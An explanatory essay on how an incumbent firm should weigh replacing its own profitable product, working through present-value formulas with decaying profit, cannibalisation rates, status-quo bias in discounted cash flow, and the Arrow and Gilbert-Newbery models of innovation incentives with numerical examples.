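# Should a dominant firm replace its own profitable product? How to reason about the choice under uncertainty

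## The decision and the terms needed to state it

A firm that earns most of the profit in its market, which economists call an incumbent, often earns it from a single product. When a new product or technology appears that could replace the old one, the incumbent can keep collecting profit from the old product. It can also build the successor itself, knowing that many of the buyers will be its existing customers. Marketing researchers call this loss of a firm's old sales to its own new product cannibalisation. The incumbent knows fairly well what the old product earns today, but it does not know whether or when anything will displace that product, or whether the firm that does so will be itself, an established rival, or an entrant, meaning a firm with no profit from the old product to lose.

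Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James describe a choice of this kind at Toyota in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*. Toyota released the Prius, the first mass-produced hybrid car, in 1997. In 2006 Tesla, then an upstart, bet its future on fully electric cars. Toyota could invest in hybrids, all-electric cars or both, and it bet on hybrids. In July 2020 Tesla overtook Toyota as the world's most valuable carmaker. This is not enough to show that Toyota chose badly, because market value reflects investors' forecasts, and the choice should be judged by what Toyota could have known at the time.

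Economists debate this question with models, while managers use stories. For example, in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) models an incumbent that is reluctant to replace its existing profit but wants to enter the new market before a rival does. The managers' main story is about carriage makers who ignored the car, which Blank (2025) retells in *Blind to Disruption* for companies now facing AI.

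### What the firm can do

Five actions cover most of the ground:

- Harvest: take profit from the old product and invest little in it or in a successor.
- Wait: hold back from the successor for now, but keep the people and knowledge needed to build it later.
- Run a small trial: sell the successor in one place or to one group of customers and see how it does.
- Run both products: invest in the successor at scale and keep selling the old product beside it.
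- Switch fully: invest in the successor, accept the loss of old profit that follows, and let the old product go.

Harvesting and waiting can look identical in a company's accounts for a year or two, since neither involves much spending. Later, the firm that waited can still build the successor, but the firm that harvested may no longer employ anyone who knows how.

Some incumbents instead invest more in the old product. *Invest or Exit?* (Kwon, 2009) gives the example of companies that made 14-inch disk drives, which dominated the mainframe market until the mid-1970s. Between 1978 and 1980, several entrants brought out 8-inch drives, which held too little data and cost too much per megabyte for mainframes, and sold them to makers of smaller computers. Two thirds of the dozen or so established manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch drive. They kept increasing the capacity of their 14-inch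 drives for high-end mainframe customers, and eventually only the vertically integrated ones stayed in the business.

Kwon shows that such spending can be rational. In his model, profit drifts downwards with random swings, and the firm can carry on, quit for good, or make a single investment that raises the profit rate. The best policy is to invest if profit rises above an upper threshold, quit if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise carry on. After investing, the firm only has to decide when to quit, which it does at a third threshold. The firm should also tolerate some losses before quitting, because profit may recover. However, the successor product appears in this model only as a possible cause of the decline, and building it is not one of the firm's options.

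Running both products is a matter of proportion, and Lianos and Sloev (2026), in *Product Cycle and the Industry Cycle*, work out what the proportion should be. Their firm splits a budget between spending on the old product, *x*, which pays off in the current period, and spending on the new one, *z*, which pays off in the next. The best ratio is

z / x = (η / θ) × h × a^(ρ − 1)

Here *a* is current demand in the industry, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of an unusual level of demand persists into the next period. The numbers η and θ measure how strongly spending on the new and old products, respectively, raises profit, and *h* is a constant that allows for average shocks to demand. The exponent is negative, so the ratio falls when demand rises. With ρ at 0.5, a doubling of demand multiplies the ratio by about 0.71, so a firm that had spent equally on both products would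 spend about 71 cents on the new one for each dollar on the old. The ratio falls because a boom raises the old product's profit at once, while only part of the boom will last until the new product starts to earn.

The result can reverse when the firm cannot borrow freely. Suppose the new product runs into trouble halfway and needs more cash, and the firm's ability to find that cash depends on what the old product has just earned. Strong earnings from the old product then make the new one more likely to survive. Spending tilts towards the new product in a boom if ρ plus a second number exceeds 1, where the second number measures how steeply the new product's chance of survival rises with the old product's cash flow. Lianos and Sloev do not test either result on data, and the firms in their model live for only two periods. Still, the model is a useful reminder that the old product may fund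 its successor as well as stand in its way.

### What the firm does not know

One unknown is whether the successor will stay in a niche, take over the old market, or open a market worth more than the one it replaces. In the last case, it is a transformative successor. *Responses to Disruptive Strategic Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, examines new ways of doing business, such as that of the low-cost airlines easyJet and Ryanair. It warns that such innovations do not always win, and that an established firm can hurt itself by rushing to copy them.

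The incumbent's loss depends on who buys the new product as well as on how much it sells. Chandrasekaran and colleagues built a model in which people may give up an old technology more slowly than they take up the new one. They fitted it to the spread of seven pairs of old and new technologies across 105 countries and to sales of three pairs across 40 countries. They found that new technologies often bring down dominant incumbents, but not always, and sometimes slowly. The result depends on the mix of buyers. Switchers stop using the old product, dual users keep both, and leapfroggers go straight to the new technology. A successor that grows mainly through dual users does the old product much less harm than one of equal size that grows through switchers.

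The date is uncertain too. It came quickly for the disk drive makers. Mainframe customers did not want 8-inch drives at first, but these drives dominated the mainframe market by the mid-1980s, well within a decade of their launch. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, incumbents often hold back until the market for a new technology is large enough to be profitable. Waiting is sensible only if the firm can catch up afterwards.

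It is also uncertain who will own the successor. Unlike the successor's size, this depends partly on the incumbent's own decision. The firm may keep a rival out by building early, or make entry easier by harvesting. An estimate of how likely an entrant is to launch must therefore include an assumption about what the incumbent does in the meantime.

### Present value and the discount rate

Switching costs money now and earns it later, while harvesting earns money now and perhaps little later. To compare them, the firm converts every future sum into its present value, which is what the sum is worth today. If money can earn 10% a year elsewhere, 110 received a year from now is worth 110 ÷ 1.10 = 100 today.

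The 10% in that line is the discount rate. Firms use it as a required return, or hurdle rate, and accept a project if its expected return is higher (Gormsen and Huber, 2025, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*). A project that costs 100 and pays back 108 after a year fails a 10% hurdle, because 108 ÷ 1.10 is 98.2, which is less than the cost.

Firms often require a higher rate of return from a risky new venture than from their existing business. In Damodaran's *Side Costs and Benefits*, a bookshop called Bookscape considers selling online. The appropriate rate is 10.30% for the bookshop as a whole and 18.12% for the online venture. An amount of 100 to be received in ten years is worth about 37.5 today at the lower rate and about 18.9 at the higher, so the choice of rate alone can halve the value of a successor's distant profits. A firm ought to debate openly whether the extra risk justifies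 such a gap, since the choice of rate can determine the decision before anyone has discussed the product.

### Profit that lasts and profit that decays

For a profit that stays the same every year for ever, the present value is very simple:

present value = yearly profit ÷ discount rate

Welch's *Stock and Bond Valuation* gives the example of $2 a year for ever, starting a year from now. At 10%, this is worth 2 ÷ 0.10 = $20, because $20 in an account paying 10% would yield $2 a year without ever shrinking. Assuming that the payments never end has little effect on the value, since the first 50 are worth $19.83 of the $20.

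An old product under threat will probably not earn the same amount for ever. Its decay rate is the yearly rate at which its profit shrinks. At a decay rate of 10%, a profit of 50 falls to 45 the next year and to 40.5 the year after. The formula then becomes

present value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate + decay rate)

*P* is next year's profit, *r* is the discount rate and *d* is the decay rate. Next year's profit is worth P ÷ (1 + r) today. Each later year's profit is (1 − d) times the previous year's, and the firm discounts it for one more year, so each term in the sum equals the one before multiplied by (1 − d) ÷ (1 + r). A series of this kind adds up to its first term divided by one minus the multiplier. One minus the multiplier is (r + d) ÷ (1 + r), so the sum is P ÷ (r + d).

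Textbooks usually present this as a formula for growth. The open textbook chapter *Growth Perpetuities* divides next year's cash flow by the discount rate minus the growth rate, and Welch notes that the growth rate can be negative. When profit decays, the formula therefore adds the decay rate to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 10%, a yearly profit that starts at $2 next year is worth 2 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $40 if it grows by 5% a year, $20 if it stays level and 2 ÷ (0.10 + 0.10) = $10 if it decays by 10% a year.

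The numerator should be next year's profit, but it is easy to use this year's by mistake. A product that earned 50 this year and decays by 10% a year will earn 45 next year, so at a 10% discount rate it is worth 45 ÷ 0.20 = 225. Using this year's profit would give 250. Welch treats these formulas as rough estimates, since growth rates and discount rates change and no firm lasts forever. For an old product, the assumption of a smooth decline is more likely to be the problem, because sales can hold up for years and then collapse.

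### The cannibalisation rate

The cannibalisation rate is the share of a new product's sales taken from the same firm's other products. Marketing Dictionary's *Cannibalization* excludes sales taken from rivals. The new product normally takes sales from the old one, but *On inverse product cannibalisation* (2018) presents a statistical model for testing whether Apple's iPhone took market share from the later iPad.

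Mason and Jayaram (2018), in *Don't Get Eaten! Understanding and Handling Cannibalization Risk*, describe a hypothetical $1 million market in which brand A sells $500,000. A's owner launches a sister brand that sells $150,000 while the market stays the same size. Of that, $100,000 comes from A and $50,000 from a competitor, so the cannibalisation rate is 100,000 ÷ 150,000, or 67%. The usual forecast, which marketers call fair share draw, assumes that a newcomer takes sales from each brand in proportion to its market share, so it would have predicted 50%.

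Brand A has lost 100,000 ÷ 500,000, or 20%, of its own sales. "20% cannibalisation" may mean either ratio, and the two can differ widely. A tiny new product might take all its buyers from the old one yet barely reduce the old one's sales.

Sales are also only a substitute for profit, which Mason and Jayaram call the real measure. Suppose that brand A makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales and the sister brand makes 20 cents. The owner's sales rise by $50,000, but it gives up $40,000 of profit on A to earn $30,000 on the sister brand. If the margins were reversed, it would give up $20,000 to earn $60,000.

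Cannibalization rates are more often made up than measured. In *Estimating Cannibalization Rates for Pioneering Innovations*, van Heerde, Srinivasan and Dekimpe (2012) used weekly sales and advertising data to study the US launch of the Lexus RX300, which they describe as the first crossover between a luxury car and an off-road vehicle. About 26% of its demand came from Lexus's own models, all in another vehicle category, so 74% of its sales were a net addition for Lexus. Some 36% of demand was new, and the rest came from other brands. The study covers only one car, and they say that general conclusions need more research. The RX300 also did not threaten to make the luxury sedan obsolete, so a true successor could well have a much higher rate.

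### The example firm

The calculations from here on use one hypothetical firm. Its old product earns 100 a year, in arbitrary currency units, and its discount rate is 10%. It can spend 300 to build a successor that would earn 80 a year and replace all of the old product's sales.

The example makes many simplifying assumptions. The firm knows every figure for certain. If it builds the successor, it pays the 300 today. Whichever product it sells earns its first profit a year from now and the same amount every year after that. The successor attracts no new customers and every old customer moves to it, so the cannibalisation rate is 100% by either way of counting. The old profit stops as soon as the new profit starts. The successor earns less than the old product because it makes less on each customer. The firm must build now or never, without a trial, and cannot reverse its choice. No rival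 does anything. The same discount rate applies to both products, and the firm can pay the 300 without borrowing.

The example also leaves out the people in the firm. In Soleimani and Stauffer's decision framework for managers, the right response to a disruptive innovation depends on its urgency and on the firm's internal capability and resistance. The example firm is fully capable and faces no internal resistance. Later sections relax these assumptions, though not all at once.

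The assumption of a steady 100 deserves the most suspicion, as a classroom question from Damodaran shows. Disney plans a theme park in Rio de Janeiro and expects 20% of the park's revenue to come from people who would otherwise have visited its parks in the United States. Should it count all of the new park's revenue or only the other 80%? It should count 80% if those visitors would certainly have gone to Disney in Florida or California. If some of them would have switched to a competitor by then, Disney would have lost their money anyway, so it should count what they spend at the new park too. Likewise, the example firm should count the 100 as a cost of switching only for as long as the old product would have kept earning it.

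## What the old product would earn if the firm did nothing

The first figure to estimate is the baseline, the profit the old product would earn without the successor. For the example firm, the baseline is enough to decide whether to replace the product.

If the old profit lasts forever, harvesting is worth 100 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000. The successor would earn 80 a year, which is worth 800, and cost 300 to build, so switching is worth 500. The firm should therefore harvest.

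Now suppose a rival's new product draws customers away. The old product still earns 100 next year, but after that its profit shrinks by 25% a year. Harvesting is then worth 100 ÷ (0.10 + 0.25), or about 286. Switching is still worth 500, so it is the better choice, although nothing about the successor has changed.

The two choices are worth the same when 100 ÷ (0.10 + *d*) = 500, where *d* is the decay rate. The break-even decay rate is therefore 10% a year.

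| Decay rate of old profit | Value of harvesting | Value of switching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 500 | Harvest |
| 5% | 667 | 500 | Harvest |
| 10% | 500 | 500 | Equal |
| 25% | 286 | 500 | Switch |
| 50% | 167 | 500 | Switch |

At a 10% decay rate, profit takes about six and a half years to halve. Even at 25% decay, a firm that switches trails a firm that harvests in total cash until the ninth year, because it starts 300 behind. A manager whose bonus depends on the next three years would harvest in every row of the table.

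The old product may also earn the full 100 a year for some years and nothing afterwards. Seven such years are worth about 487 and eight are worth about 533, so the firm should switch if it expects the old product to last seven years or less.

These figures generously assume that the successor's profit of 80 a year never shrinks. A firm that is pessimistic about its old product and optimistic about its new one can make almost any switch look good. *Competitive Advantage Period*, published by Counterpoint Global (2026), states the usual economic view that competition, maturing markets and ageing eventually reduce every business to earning only its cost of capital. Matthews (2018), in *Creative Destruction and the Perpetual Growth Assumption*, warns that valuers who assume endless growth for a mature company will overvalue it if a new technology reverses that growth. Both points apply to the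 successor too. If its profit decays by 5% a year, it is worth 80 ÷ 0.15 = 533, and switching is worth 233. That is less than the 286 from harvesting the old product, even with the old profit decaying at 25%.

### When the successor takes only some of the old sales

The example firm loses every old sale to its successor, but most launches take only some of their buyers from the firm's other products. Suppose the old product earns a margin of 10 per unit, after the cost of making and selling that unit, and the new one earns 6. For every 100 units of the new product, the firm earns 600. If 50 of the buyers would otherwise have bought the old product, the firm gives up 500 and comes out 100 ahead. If 70 of them would have, it gives up 700 and comes out 100 behind. The break-even point is 60 buyers. In general, a launch pays, before fixed costs, if

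cannibalisation rate < new unit margin ÷ old unit margin

Wharton's *Break-Even Cannibalization Rate (BECR)* gives the same 60% limit in an exercise about a drug company with one pain reliever that earns $5 a unit and a cheaper one that earns $3. If the new product has the higher margin, the limit is above 100%, and the launch pays even if every buyer comes from the old product. The Lexus RX300 had a cannibalisation rate of about 26%, so to break even it needed only a little over a quarter of the margin on the cars it displaced.

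Fixed costs make the test stricter. Leaving out tax, the formula in a pricing tutorial from Imperial College London (2024) amounts to this:

break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ (new margin − cannibalisation rate × old margin)

With a fixed cost of 300 and margins of 6 on the new product and 10 on the old, the firm must sell 50 new units to break even if none replace old sales, 150 if 40% do, 300 if 50% do and 600 if 55% do. At 60%, the new product can no longer break even, and close to that limit a small error in the forecast rate can double the sales needed.

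New customers make switching more valuable because the firm earns a margin on them without losing one on the old product. Mason and Jayaram list three sources of revenue besides the firm's own products: people new to the category, extra purchases by existing customers, and rivals' customers. Suppose the example firm has 100 customers who each bring in a profit of 1 a year, and that each customer of the successor brings in 0.80. If all 100 move and 50 new ones join, the successor earns 120 a year and switching is worth 1,200 − 300 = 900. That is still less than the 1,000 the old product would be worth if its profit never declined, but the break-even decay rate drops from 10% to about 1%. With 63 new customers, switching is worth more even if the old product would never have declined.

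Market growth of this kind may be common. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Disruption Opportunity* states that the total market grew in every industry that disruption changed. However, this claim covers only industries in which the new product succeeded, and the incumbent may not get a share of the growth.

In the case above where 70 of 100 buyers come from the old product, suppose that half of the 70 would have left for a rival if the firm had done nothing. The firm then gives up 350 rather than 700 in profit on the old product, so the launch gains 250 instead of losing 100.

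The more easily rivals can offer a substitute, the less of the loss a firm should count, according to NYU Stern's *Discussion Issues and Derivations*. Kellogg's can ignore cannibalisation when it launches a cereal, because Post or General Foods could easily bring out something similar. Glaxo, which held the patent on the ulcer drug Zantac, should count the sales that a new ulcer drug would take from Zantac, at least until the patent runs out. Most firms are somewhere in between and should count part of the loss, and more of it if strong brand loyalty slows their rivals down.

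### Discounted cash flow and the status quo

The method used so far is discounted cash flow, which gives a project's net present value once its cost is subtracted. The example firm's switch costs 300 and cuts yearly profit from 100 to 80, a loss with a present value of 200, so its net present value is −300 − 200 = −500. If the old profit decays at 25% a year, its present value is 286 and the new profit's is 800, so the switch has a net present value of 800 − 300 − 286 = 214.

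As chiefmartec's *How finance hobbles marketing innovation* (2009) retells it, "Innovation Killers" (Clayton Christensen, Stephen Kaufman and Willy Shih, Harvard Business Review, 2008) argued that companies habitually assume their cash flow will stay the same if they don't invest. In a market full of disruptive innovation, cash flow is more likely to decline, and the firm may already be in serious trouble by the time managers notice.

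*you should be a cannibal* (2010), on Tim Kastelle's blog, applies the argument to cannibalisation and calls it the worst possible excuse for killing an innovation, since performance will decline if the firm does nothing. This goes too far, because some old products last for decades. If the example firm's old profit falls by less than 10% a year, cannibalisation is a good reason not to launch.

The 2008 article also blamed how incumbents treat sunk costs, which the firm has already paid and cannot recover, and marginal costs, the extra costs of doing a little more. In *The Trap of Marginal Thinking*, Christensen recalls that when established companies heard they needed a new sales force for a disruptive product, they replied that they had to use the one they had, while entrants said it was time to create one. These are recollections of conversations rather than data, but the logic is easy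 to check with numbers.

Suppose an incumbent has already paid for its factory and can make one more unit of the old product for 6. A successor would cost 7 a unit, with 4 going to build a new factory and 3 to run it. The incumbent compares 6 with 7 and keeps making the old product. An entrant has no factory. If an old-style factory would cost it 5 a unit to build and 6 a unit to run, it compares 11 with 7 and builds the successor.

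Both have calculated correctly for this year's production. But the incumbent's advantage lasts only until its factory wears out, when it will face the same choice between 7 and 11 as the entrant did. The advantage may end sooner. Once the entrant has built its factory, each extra unit costs it only 3, so in a price war it can charge less than 6 and still cover its running costs. Using spare capacity also has a cost because, according to NYU Stern's notes, a firm that uses it up will run out sooner and must then buy more earlier or cut back on something else.

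People objected to taking the status quo as given long before 2008. Martin's *Investment Management Summary* collects versions of this objection from the 1980s debate over factory automation. In 1987 Howell and Soucy proposed a "moving baseline", which compares an investment with what would probably happen to the firm without it. In 1988 Hayes, Wheelwright and Clark described a spiral in which managers who take the status quo as given put off investment, profitability falls, and the lower profit weakens the case for the next investment.

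Martin reproduces a numerical example that Sinason gave in 1991. A firm with revenue of $1 million can spend $250,000 on a new technology that loses $20,000 in its first year, then brings in $80,000 in the second and $190,000 in the third. At a discount rate of 8%, the project loses about $49,000 in present value. Without the project, however, the firm's market share would fall from 20% to 19% over the three years, and its revenue would be lower by $5,000, $25,000 and $50,000. If the firm counts those avoided losses as gains, the project earns about $16,600 in present value.

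In Sinason's example, a drop of one percentage point in market share is enough to reverse the decision. But Sinason wrongly treats each dollar of lost revenue as a dollar of lost cash, although a firm that sells less also spends less on materials and labour. If the firm saves more than about a quarter of the lost revenue, the project loses money again. On the other hand, the calculation stops after three years, while the lost market share would probably keep costing the firm money.

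Howell and Soucy thought discounted cash flow was the appropriate method but the inputs were wrong. Martin summarises the defence similarly, saying that the technique is valid if managers use it correctly, and that a company misuses it by leaving out whatever is hard to quantify. The example firm supports this defence, because the same formula shows harvesting is better at 0% decay and switching is better at 25%, and both results are right if the decay rate is right.

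Howell and Soucy also warned against discount rates that are too high. If the example firm discounts the successor's profit at 15% because the venture is risky, switching is worth 233, and it is the better choice only if the old profit would decay by more than about 33% a year.

McGrath and Hirzmann (2023), in *NPV doesn't work for risky, high-potential projects*, object to the net present value (NPV) method itself. Its users assume that a firm will finish whatever it starts, whereas most truly new ventures should stop early. They describe an IT company's planned product that was worth −23.3 if the company committed to the whole plan, but +7.2 if it could stop after each step. Changing the estimate of what the old product would earn doesn't fix this problem. However, they are objecting to treating a series of decisions as one, and a firm can still discount the cash flows of each possible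 path.

### Estimating the decay rate

The firm has to forecast what the old product would earn if it did nothing, which is harder than assuming that profit will stay constant. Luis (2000), in a summary of *A dynamic model for present value capital expenditure analysis*, says that a firm can at best make an educated estimate of what competitors will do and how the market will respond. The firm can start with past profit, but profit may not fall until the successor is well established, so the firm also needs signs that appear earlier.

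The old product's customer base can shrink because fewer new customers join. Suppose 15 of every 100 customers leave each year for ordinary reasons and 15 new ones replace them. If newcomers start choosing the successor and only 5 join for every 100 existing customers, the customer base shrinks by 10% a year, which is the example firm's break-even rate. Surveys of existing customers would show nothing unusual, since none of them has become more likely to leave. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn managers not to underestimate growth through leapfroggers, especially in developing countries. Leapfroggers adopt the successor without ever buying the old product, so they do not appear among its lost customers.

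Price pressure can also reduce profit while unit sales hold steady. If a product sells for 10 and costs 6 to make, a 5% price cut lowers the margin from 4 to 3.5, so the firm earns 12.5% less on the same number of units. Discounts, free extras and longer contracts at lower rates deserve as much attention as list prices.

Losing the least profitable uses is harder to recognise as bad news. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth*, entrants attack the less profitable customers, and established firms are always motivated to move towards more profitable ones. Suppose 60 customers bring in a profit of 1.5 each and another 40 bring in 0.25 each, for a total of 100. If all 40 leave, profit falls by only 10%, while average profit per customer rises from 1 to 1.5. A manager who watches the average will think the business is improving. Similarly, if a search engine such as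 Google lost searches that carry no advertising, its revenue would barely change at first.

Any of these signs can mislead. *Killer Technologies* (2019), drawing on earlier work on substitution, notes that an old technology often improves when a new one threatens it. The improvement may keep customers for only a few more years, making the decay rate look lower than it will be, or it may hold off the successor for a long time. Early figures do not distinguish the two cases.

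An old product's profit may fall for reasons unrelated to a successor. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a review of 77 cases with industry experts. Only a handful fitted all four elements of Christensen's theory well, and most involved other forces or outcomes that the theory did not predict, including legacy costs, large numbers of competitors and changing social conditions. If pension costs are reducing a firm's profit, launching a new product will not remove them.

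Formal forecasts share this weakness. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, covers models of one technology replacing another, such as compact discs replacing cassettes, and cautions that their predictions can depend on prices, regulation and further innovations. In its example of renewable power displacing nuclear power, much of the change resulted from Germany's energy policy from around 2000. A decay rate from that market would be a poor guide to a market without such a policy.

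The people who estimate the decay rate usually have a stake in it, too. The team that wants to build the successor gains from a high rate, and the managers of the old product gain from a low one. Luis suggests worst-case, most likely and best-case scenarios, which at least make the disagreement visible. The firm should then value each scenario separately and average the values, not the decay rates. If decay rates of 0% and 20% are equally likely, perhaps because nobody knows whether a rival will come, harvesting is worth 1,000 or 333, an average of 667. Putting the average rate of 10% into the formula gives 500, which would make harvesting look no better than switching when it is worth 167 more.

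## Why a secure leader gains less from innovating, and a threatened one may gain more

An incumbent's gain from an invention also depends on the baseline. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a firm already earning a large profit gains less from an invention than an outsider with no profit would. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that the reverse can be true if the incumbent expects a rival to get the invention. One numerical example is enough to derive both results.

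### The replacement effect

Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units of a product a year at price *P*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist earns most by charging 80, halfway between 60 and 100. It sells 20 units at a margin of 20 and earns 400 a year. An invention then cuts the unit cost to 40. The best price drops to 70, and the monopolist sells 30 units at a margin of 30 and earns 900 a year, 500 more than before.

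Now suppose that many identical firms sell the product. Competition holds the price at 60, the firms sell 40 units in total, and none of them makes a profit. An independent inventor finds the same cheaper method and charges them a royalty on each unit. The inventor would earn the most at a price of 70, but the firms can go back to the old method and sell at 60, so the royalty cannot exceed 20. The inventor earns 20 × 40 = 800, or slightly less if it makes the product itself and sells just under 60.

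The invention is therefore worth 800 to the inventor and 500 to the monopolist. Economists call this gap the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already had. The monopolist does have one advantage, since nobody competes with it using the old method and it earns 900 with the invention instead of 800. Chen and Schwartz (2010), in *Product Innovation Incentives*, split the difference between the two gains accordingly:

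monopolist's gain − inventor's gain = (900 − 800) − (400 − 0) = −300

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) proved that a monopolist always gains less from a cost reduction than an inventor supplying a competitive industry. A cut in unit cost is worth the size of the cut times the number of units. Suppose a monopolist sells 20 units before the invention and 30 after it. A cut of 20 per unit is then worth between 400 and 600. In a competitive industry that sells 40 units, the inventor collects 20 on each, or 800. Monopolists keep output low to hold the price up, so they have fewer units on which to save.

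The size of the invention matters too:

| New unit cost | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain | Difference | Inventor's gain ÷ monopolist's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 175 | 1.78 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 300 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 400 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 2,100 | 2,500 | 400 | 1.19 |

At a cost of 20, the monopoly price is 60, the same as the old method's cost, so the old method no longer limits what the inventor can charge. Economists call such an innovation drastic. As the cost falls further, both gains keep growing, but the difference between them stays at 400, the monopolist's entire old profit. The replacement effect therefore gives a leader a strong reason to neglect small improvements but a rather weak one to neglect a transformative successor, because an old profit of 400 matters little beside a new one of 10,000.

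Arrow's result depends on the monopolist being secure, and he assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He considered a temporary monopoly, which new firms could challenge with their own inventions, closer to competition. He also set aside the difficulty of collecting payment for an invention, though he accepted that a monopolist might find this easier. If copying left the independent inventor with only 60% of its gain, it would earn 480 instead of 800, slightly less than the monopolist's 500.

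### When an entrant would otherwise get the invention

Suppose the numbers are the same, but an entrant will get the cheaper method unless the incumbent gets it first. The entrant would charge just under 60, sell 40 units and earn 800 a year. The incumbent, whose cost would still be 60 a unit, would sell nothing and lose the 400 it earns today. With the invention, it would earn 900 instead of zero, so the invention is worth 900 a year to the incumbent and 800 to the entrant. In an auction, the incumbent would win with a bid just over 800.

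This preemption leaves the incumbent with about 100 a year after it pays for the invention, down from 400. Its managers might well look back on the purchase as a disaster, but the firm would have earned nothing if it had lost the auction.

In general, the incumbent outbids the entrant if

monopoly profit with the invention − incumbent's duopoly profit > entrant's duopoly profit

The two duopoly profits are what each firm earns if the entrant wins. The inequality therefore requires that one firm owning both technologies earn more than two rivals owning one each earn together. It usually will, since a single owner could copy whatever the rivals would have done and collect their combined profit, and it can generally do better by not undercutting itself. The inequality also holds in this example without a price war. If the two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the price settles at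 about 67, the entrant earns 711 and the incumbent earns 44. The invention is then worth 856 to the incumbent and 711 to the entrant, a wider gap than before.

The gap closes when the innovation is drastic. With a unit cost of 20, either firm can charge the full monopoly price of 60 and earn 1,600. The old method adds nothing to either firm's profit, so each would bid 1,600. The threat of entry has raised the incumbent's gain from 1,200 to 1,600. On this argument, a leader has exactly as much reason as an entrant to own a successor that would wipe out the leader's old product.

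A leader may even buy an invention that it has no use for. Suppose a patent covers a different method that also costs 60 a unit. It would save the incumbent nothing but would let an entrant into the market. If the two firms then competed by choosing output, each would earn a profit of 178. The incumbent would lose 222 of its 400 profit, while the entrant would gain only 178, so the incumbent would outbid the entrant for the patent and leave it unused.

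### Where preemption breaks down

An incumbent may have to buy and shelve many patents to keep an entrant out. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) shows that when there are several such patents, the incumbent has to win all of them, while the entrant needs only one. The incumbent must therefore pay 178 for each. Two cost 356, more than the 222 it would be protecting, so it gives up on keeping the entrant out. With new patents arriving every year, even a successful defence would not last. This seriously limits the strategy for a leader whose product could be overtaken by many different technologies at once.

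Preemption is also harder when several firms already share the market. With two incumbents at a cost of 60, each earns 178, and a third firm would cut each incumbent's profit to 100. Each incumbent would therefore bid up to 78 to keep the entrant out, while the entrant would bid up to 100 to get in. Together the incumbents would lose 156, so they could outbid the entrant, but each would rather the other paid. Vickers finds that a joint research venture can solve this problem when the innovation is minor.

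The auction itself is another weakness, because only the winner of an auction pays, whereas a firm that loses a research race does not get its money back. If both firms lose what they spend, the result depends heavily on who commits first. An incumbent that goes first must spend about 800 to discourage the entrant, and keeps 100. An entrant that goes first spends nothing, because it knows that the incumbent will outspend it, and the incumbent then wins for almost nothing. It is odd for going second to be an advantage in a race. Vickers concluded that letting each firm make a single spending decision was too crude, and with Christopher Harris he built models in which the firms take turns. Going first is never a disadvantage in those models, and a firm that falls far enough behind gives up.

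Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly ruled out a sale of the patent after one firm wins it. If the entrant wins, it can sell the patent for perhaps 850 to the incumbent, to whom it is worth 900. Winning is then worth 850 to both firms, because the incumbent avoids paying 850 and the entrant receives 850. Since both have the same incentive, the firm that is better at research wins.

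Gilbert and Newbery replied that firms able to trade patents could also trade research staff and equipment, so the incumbent could buy the entrant's advantage beforehand. Vickers agreed with them in most cases, partly because competition authorities would probably not let a monopolist buy the one patent that threatened it. Salant's objection is stronger where regulators allow leaders to buy young rivals, because the leader can let others invent and then buy them, though the price will reflect how much the leader stands to lose.

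Finally, the argument assumes that the winner can keep the invention to itself. Chen and Schwartz cite work by Katz and Shapiro showing that when imitation is possible, a firm may benefit from a rival's innovation, so a threatened monopolist can have less reason to innovate than a secure one.

### When the date of success is random

The replacement effect matters again if firms can't know in advance when their research will succeed. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, each firm chooses how much to spend on research, and spending more raises its chance of success at any moment. The incumbent keeps its old profit until one of the firms succeeds.

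Vickers gives a compact version for a drastic innovation. Let *V* be the present value of winning, π the incumbent's current yearly profit and *r* the discount rate. The incumbent's research succeeds at a yearly rate *x* and the entrant's at a yearly rate *y*, and reaching the rate *x* costs *c(x)* a year. Then

value of the race to the incumbent = (π + xV − c(x)) ÷ (r + x + y)

This has the same form as the formula for a decaying profit. The numerator is what the firm receives in an average year of the race, and the rate at which the race ends, *x* + *y*, acts like a decay rate. The entrant's formula is the same without π. Each firm adds research until the cost of a little more speed equals *V* minus the value of staying in the race. That value is higher for the incumbent, which earns 400 a year while it waits, so it stops adding research sooner.

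Take the drastic invention, worth 1,600 a year, or 16,000 in present value at 10%. Suppose a success rate of *x* costs 200,000 × *x*² a year, so a rate of 3% costs 180. When each firm makes its best choice given the other's, the entrant spends about 248 a year for a success rate of 3.5%, and the incumbent spends about 173 for 2.9%. The incumbent wins 45% of the time. If research costs a tenth as much, the rates rise to about 29% and 28%, and the incumbent wins 49% of the time. The incumbent then has little reason to protect its old profit, which would not last long in such a fast race.

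In this model, the incumbent is certain to spend less than the entrant only if the innovation is drastic or close enough to it. For smaller innovations, the extra reason to win that Gilbert and Newbery identified can lead the incumbent to spend more. Winning the invention that cuts the unit cost to 40 is worth 9,000 to the incumbent and 8,000 to the entrant. In the slow race above, the entrant still invests more, with a success rate of 1.8% against 1.3%. If research costs a hundredth as much and success takes only months, the incumbent invests more.

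Chen and Schwartz offer a rough formula that joins the three results. Let *p* be the probability that the entrant will also fail if the incumbent does not innovate. Then

incumbent's incentive = profit with the invention − [p × old monopoly profit + (1 − p) × duopoly profit]

In the main example, the incumbent gains 900 − 400*p* from innovating, where *p* is the probability that nobody else will bring out the successor if the firm doesn't. If *p* is 1, the incumbent is secure and gains Arrow's 500. If *p* is 0, entry is certain and it gains Gilbert and Newbery's 900. It gains more than the entrant, which would earn 800, only if *p* is below one quarter. For the drastic invention, the incumbent gains 1,600 − 400*p*, which is less than the entrant's 1,600 unless entry is certain. A manager can apply the formula by estimating *p*.

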